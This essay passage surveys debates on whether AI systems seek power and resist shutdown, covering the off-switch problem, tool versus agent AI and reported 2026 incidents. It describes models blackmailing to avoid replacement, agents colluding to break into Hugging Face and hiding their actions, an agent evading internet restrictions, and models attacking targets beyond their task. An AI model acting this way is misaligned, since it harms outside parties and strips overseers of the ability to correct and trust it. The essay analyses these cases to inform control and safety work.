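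Suppose the robot earns one point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch without losing points. A robot that only maximizes its expected score will disable the switch, even though the gain is only 0.01 points.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, an AI might be able to reach only one outcome if it is off, but nine others if it stays on. If someone ranked the ten outcomes at random, the best would be one of the nine 90% of the time, so 90% of possible goals would favour staying on. This proportion rises as staying on gives the AI more options. But developers don't choose goals at random, and real systems don't always find the best strategy. Turner has since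 complained that people apply the theorem to trained systems it doesn't describe.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, rejects the argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce them. In an online debate that year, Russell replied that the coffee robot doesn't need these drives. LeCun answered that only incompetent engineers would build a robot with a single objective and no way to add others when it misbehaved.

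His answer works in the example if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 0.05 points for disabling the switch, the robot can expect only 0.95 points by disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 10%, the robot can expect only 0.90 points by leaving it alone, and disabling it becomes worthwhile again. Engineers could prevent this with a much larger penalty, but they would still have to anticipate other ways of avoiding shutdown, such as hiding or persuading the person not to press the switch. LeCun expects them to correct such mistakes as they appear, much as governments change laws when people find loopholes. That plan is reasonable as long as the early mistakes are small and the AI doesn't stop people from correcting them.

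LeCun's contrast with evolution does not account for how language models learn. They train on text by people, who mostly want to stay alive, so they may imitate that desire even if no engineer builds it in. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional firm where they learned that someone planned to replace them. Many resorted to blackmail. The scenario left them few other options, and they may have been acting out a familiar kind of story. Even so, a model acting out such a story could do harm if it had access to real email.

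### AI without goals

If goals are the source of the trouble, one solution is to build AI that doesn't pursue any. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which shows the fastest route but doesn't drive the car. A much more capable "tool AI" could do the same for medicine or engineering, by showing people the best plan it found, explaining the alternatives, and letting them decide what to do.

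Yudkowsky replied that a person may not be able to tell whether a very clever plan is safe. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but no doctor could see every effect of an AI-designed molecule. People would still decide whether to use what the tool proposed, but this would protect them only if they understood what they were approving.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested dividing the work among many separate AI services. One might translate, another design chips, and a third test the designs, each with a limited task and budget and a deadline. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including developing better services, but no single system would need a lasting goal of its own. Suleyman seems to want something similar, since he has called for "domain-specific superintelligence" instead of a single system with total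 autonomy.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The Scientist AI could also check the actions of other AIs. Before an agent ran a command, it would estimate the chance that the command would cause harm, and software would block the command if that chance was too high. The Scientist AI wouldn't need aims of its own to do this, but it would have to recognise harm that the agent had disguised.

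The most influential objection to such designs is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that companies would turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. Suppose an AI makes 200 decisions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. That takes 100 minutes, so one employee can supervise at most four AIs in an eight-hour day. A competitor that lets its AIs make their own decisions needs far fewer people. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because they can choose what to read, calculate and try next.

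Events since 2016 have largely supported him. AI companies now sell agents, and large firms are adopting them quickly. However, his argument shows only that agents tend to beat tools that wait for approval, not that agents with lasting aims would beat agents that finish a task and stop. A company that uses an AI to process refunds gains nothing if the AI also has other aims. A bigger risk is that customers will pay for agents that run indefinitely with broad goals, such as increasing a business's profits. Governments could limit this, for instance by making companies pay for the damage their agents do, which would make human approval cheaper by comparison.

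### The Hugging Face attack

The most important evidence about how agents behave in practice comes from the OpenAI hacking test that Tegmark described in July 2026. He spoke of a single agent, but reports published in August by OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood described about 1,200. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Metz, OpenAI said that the agents took orders from one another and hid things from their creators.

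METR examined why the agents did this and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the software that scored them worked, rather than steal the answers.

The attack fits the theory of instrumental convergence well. OpenAI had given the agents a harmless-sounding goal, a high score, and they sought information, access and allies because these would help them get it. Their interest in the scoring also suggests that training may have taught them to pursue high scores even where their instructions didn't require it. That pursuit would be closer to an aim of their own, since OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking ability, not to create agents that would do anything for a high score.

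But nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that the agents had a lasting plan beyond the test. About 500 of them didn't join in, though some may not have had the chance. According to Suleyman's essay, the others told one agent to continue only if it accepted "permadeath". This is unlike an animal's drive to survive but compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that an AI will protect itself only when doing so helps it achieve its goal.

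The attack was also an engineering failure, which is why Newport called it negligence. A company can isolate a test better, watch it more closely and stop it sooner. Blaming the company is compatible with saying that the AI acted on aims of its own, since these precautions mattered only because the AI was likely to attack without them.

The attack is a poor argument for either side of the dispute about Claude. Suleyman asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had believed they had rights. It might have been worse, but the agents did great damage without any known belief of this kind. Anthropic's approach did not prevent similar failures either. On July 30 the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April.

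The incidents also raise a problem for Drexler's proposal, because dividing work among many AIs makes people safer only if the AIs stay separate. Each of OpenAI's agents had a narrow task, and OpenAI intended to keep them apart, but hundreds of them combined into a group that nobody had designed. Microsoft's code doesn't yet settle how to deal with groups of agents, and the company has asked the public for advice.

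### Actions nobody asked for

The UK AI Security Institute has tested how often models exceed their instructions. On September 28, The Next Web reported the institute's results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The tests took place in a simulation, so they harmed no outsiders.

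The rise could mean that the newer model is more willing to exceed its instructions, or only that it is better at attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both models tried to attack in 40% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. Those rates would produce the results the institute found. A completed attack is equally bad for its victims under either explanation, but developers need to know which is right, because a model that is unwilling to attack needs no barriers, while a willing one becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow.

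The test also doesn't show what customers should expect, since the public version has filters and refuses advanced hacking requests. But the filters are added to the model, and the results suggest that the model itself has not reliably learned to stay within its task, which Microsoft's code requires.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in response to the July attack, as it announced on August 18. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions were expensive for competing companies, and they are evidence against the idea that nobody can slow AI down.

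The problem continued after the pauses. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

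Shortly afterwards, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

People who fear a rival species can read this as a series of warnings, because agents kept acting beyond their instructions even after one of the world's best-funded AI companies had spent weeks improving its controls. People who see AI as a normal technology can reply that the testing worked. The company found a fault and didn't sell the product, as a car maker might delay a model with unreliable brakes.

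### How hard control is

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think controlling AI is especially hard. They criticise researchers for focusing on giving models the right values, when companies can also limit what a system may access, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it. Other industries use such methods to control dangerous machines without expecting any single safeguard to be perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give an AI power over important decisions before it had proved reliable in less important ones.

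The shelved release is good evidence for this view, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests it had to pass before reaching the public. Many of the failures also had ordinary causes, such as a badly configured test. None of them needed to be explained by a new theory of machine minds, and people were able to stop the systems once they knew what was happening.

The July attack is much harder to reconcile with it. The agents harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test, the kind of setting in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to prove itself safely. The attack ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI was supposed to be monitoring its agents, but it did not establish until July 20 that they were probably responsible.

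The agents' attempts to hide what they had done make this worse. A factory owner can rely on a pressure gauge because the boiler can't tamper with it. If an agent can alter the records its supervisors read, they also need to check records it can't reach. Banks do something similar to detect dishonest employees, but they have had centuries to learn how, and an employee, unlike an AI agent, can't quickly make a thousand copies of himself.

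"Not especially hard" could mean that engineers know how to control today's systems, or that companies will do so. The incidents are compatible with the first reading, since stricter isolation might have prevented most of them. They are strong evidence against the second, at least in 2026, because the companies with the most experience and the most to lose failed several times in six months. Control also takes time and money, and a company that pauses can't be sure its competitors will too.

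Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the longer term. Early aircraft crashed often, but flying became very safe as engineers investigated each accident and changed the next design. For AI to follow that path, controls have to improve faster than the systems they restrain. Researchers could check this by running the UK institute's test on each new model, with the companies' safeguards both on and off. If unrequested attacks became rarer in both cases while the models grew more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence would look justified. If they became rarer only with the safeguards on, people would be depending on those safeguards to restrain systems that were still inclined to attack.
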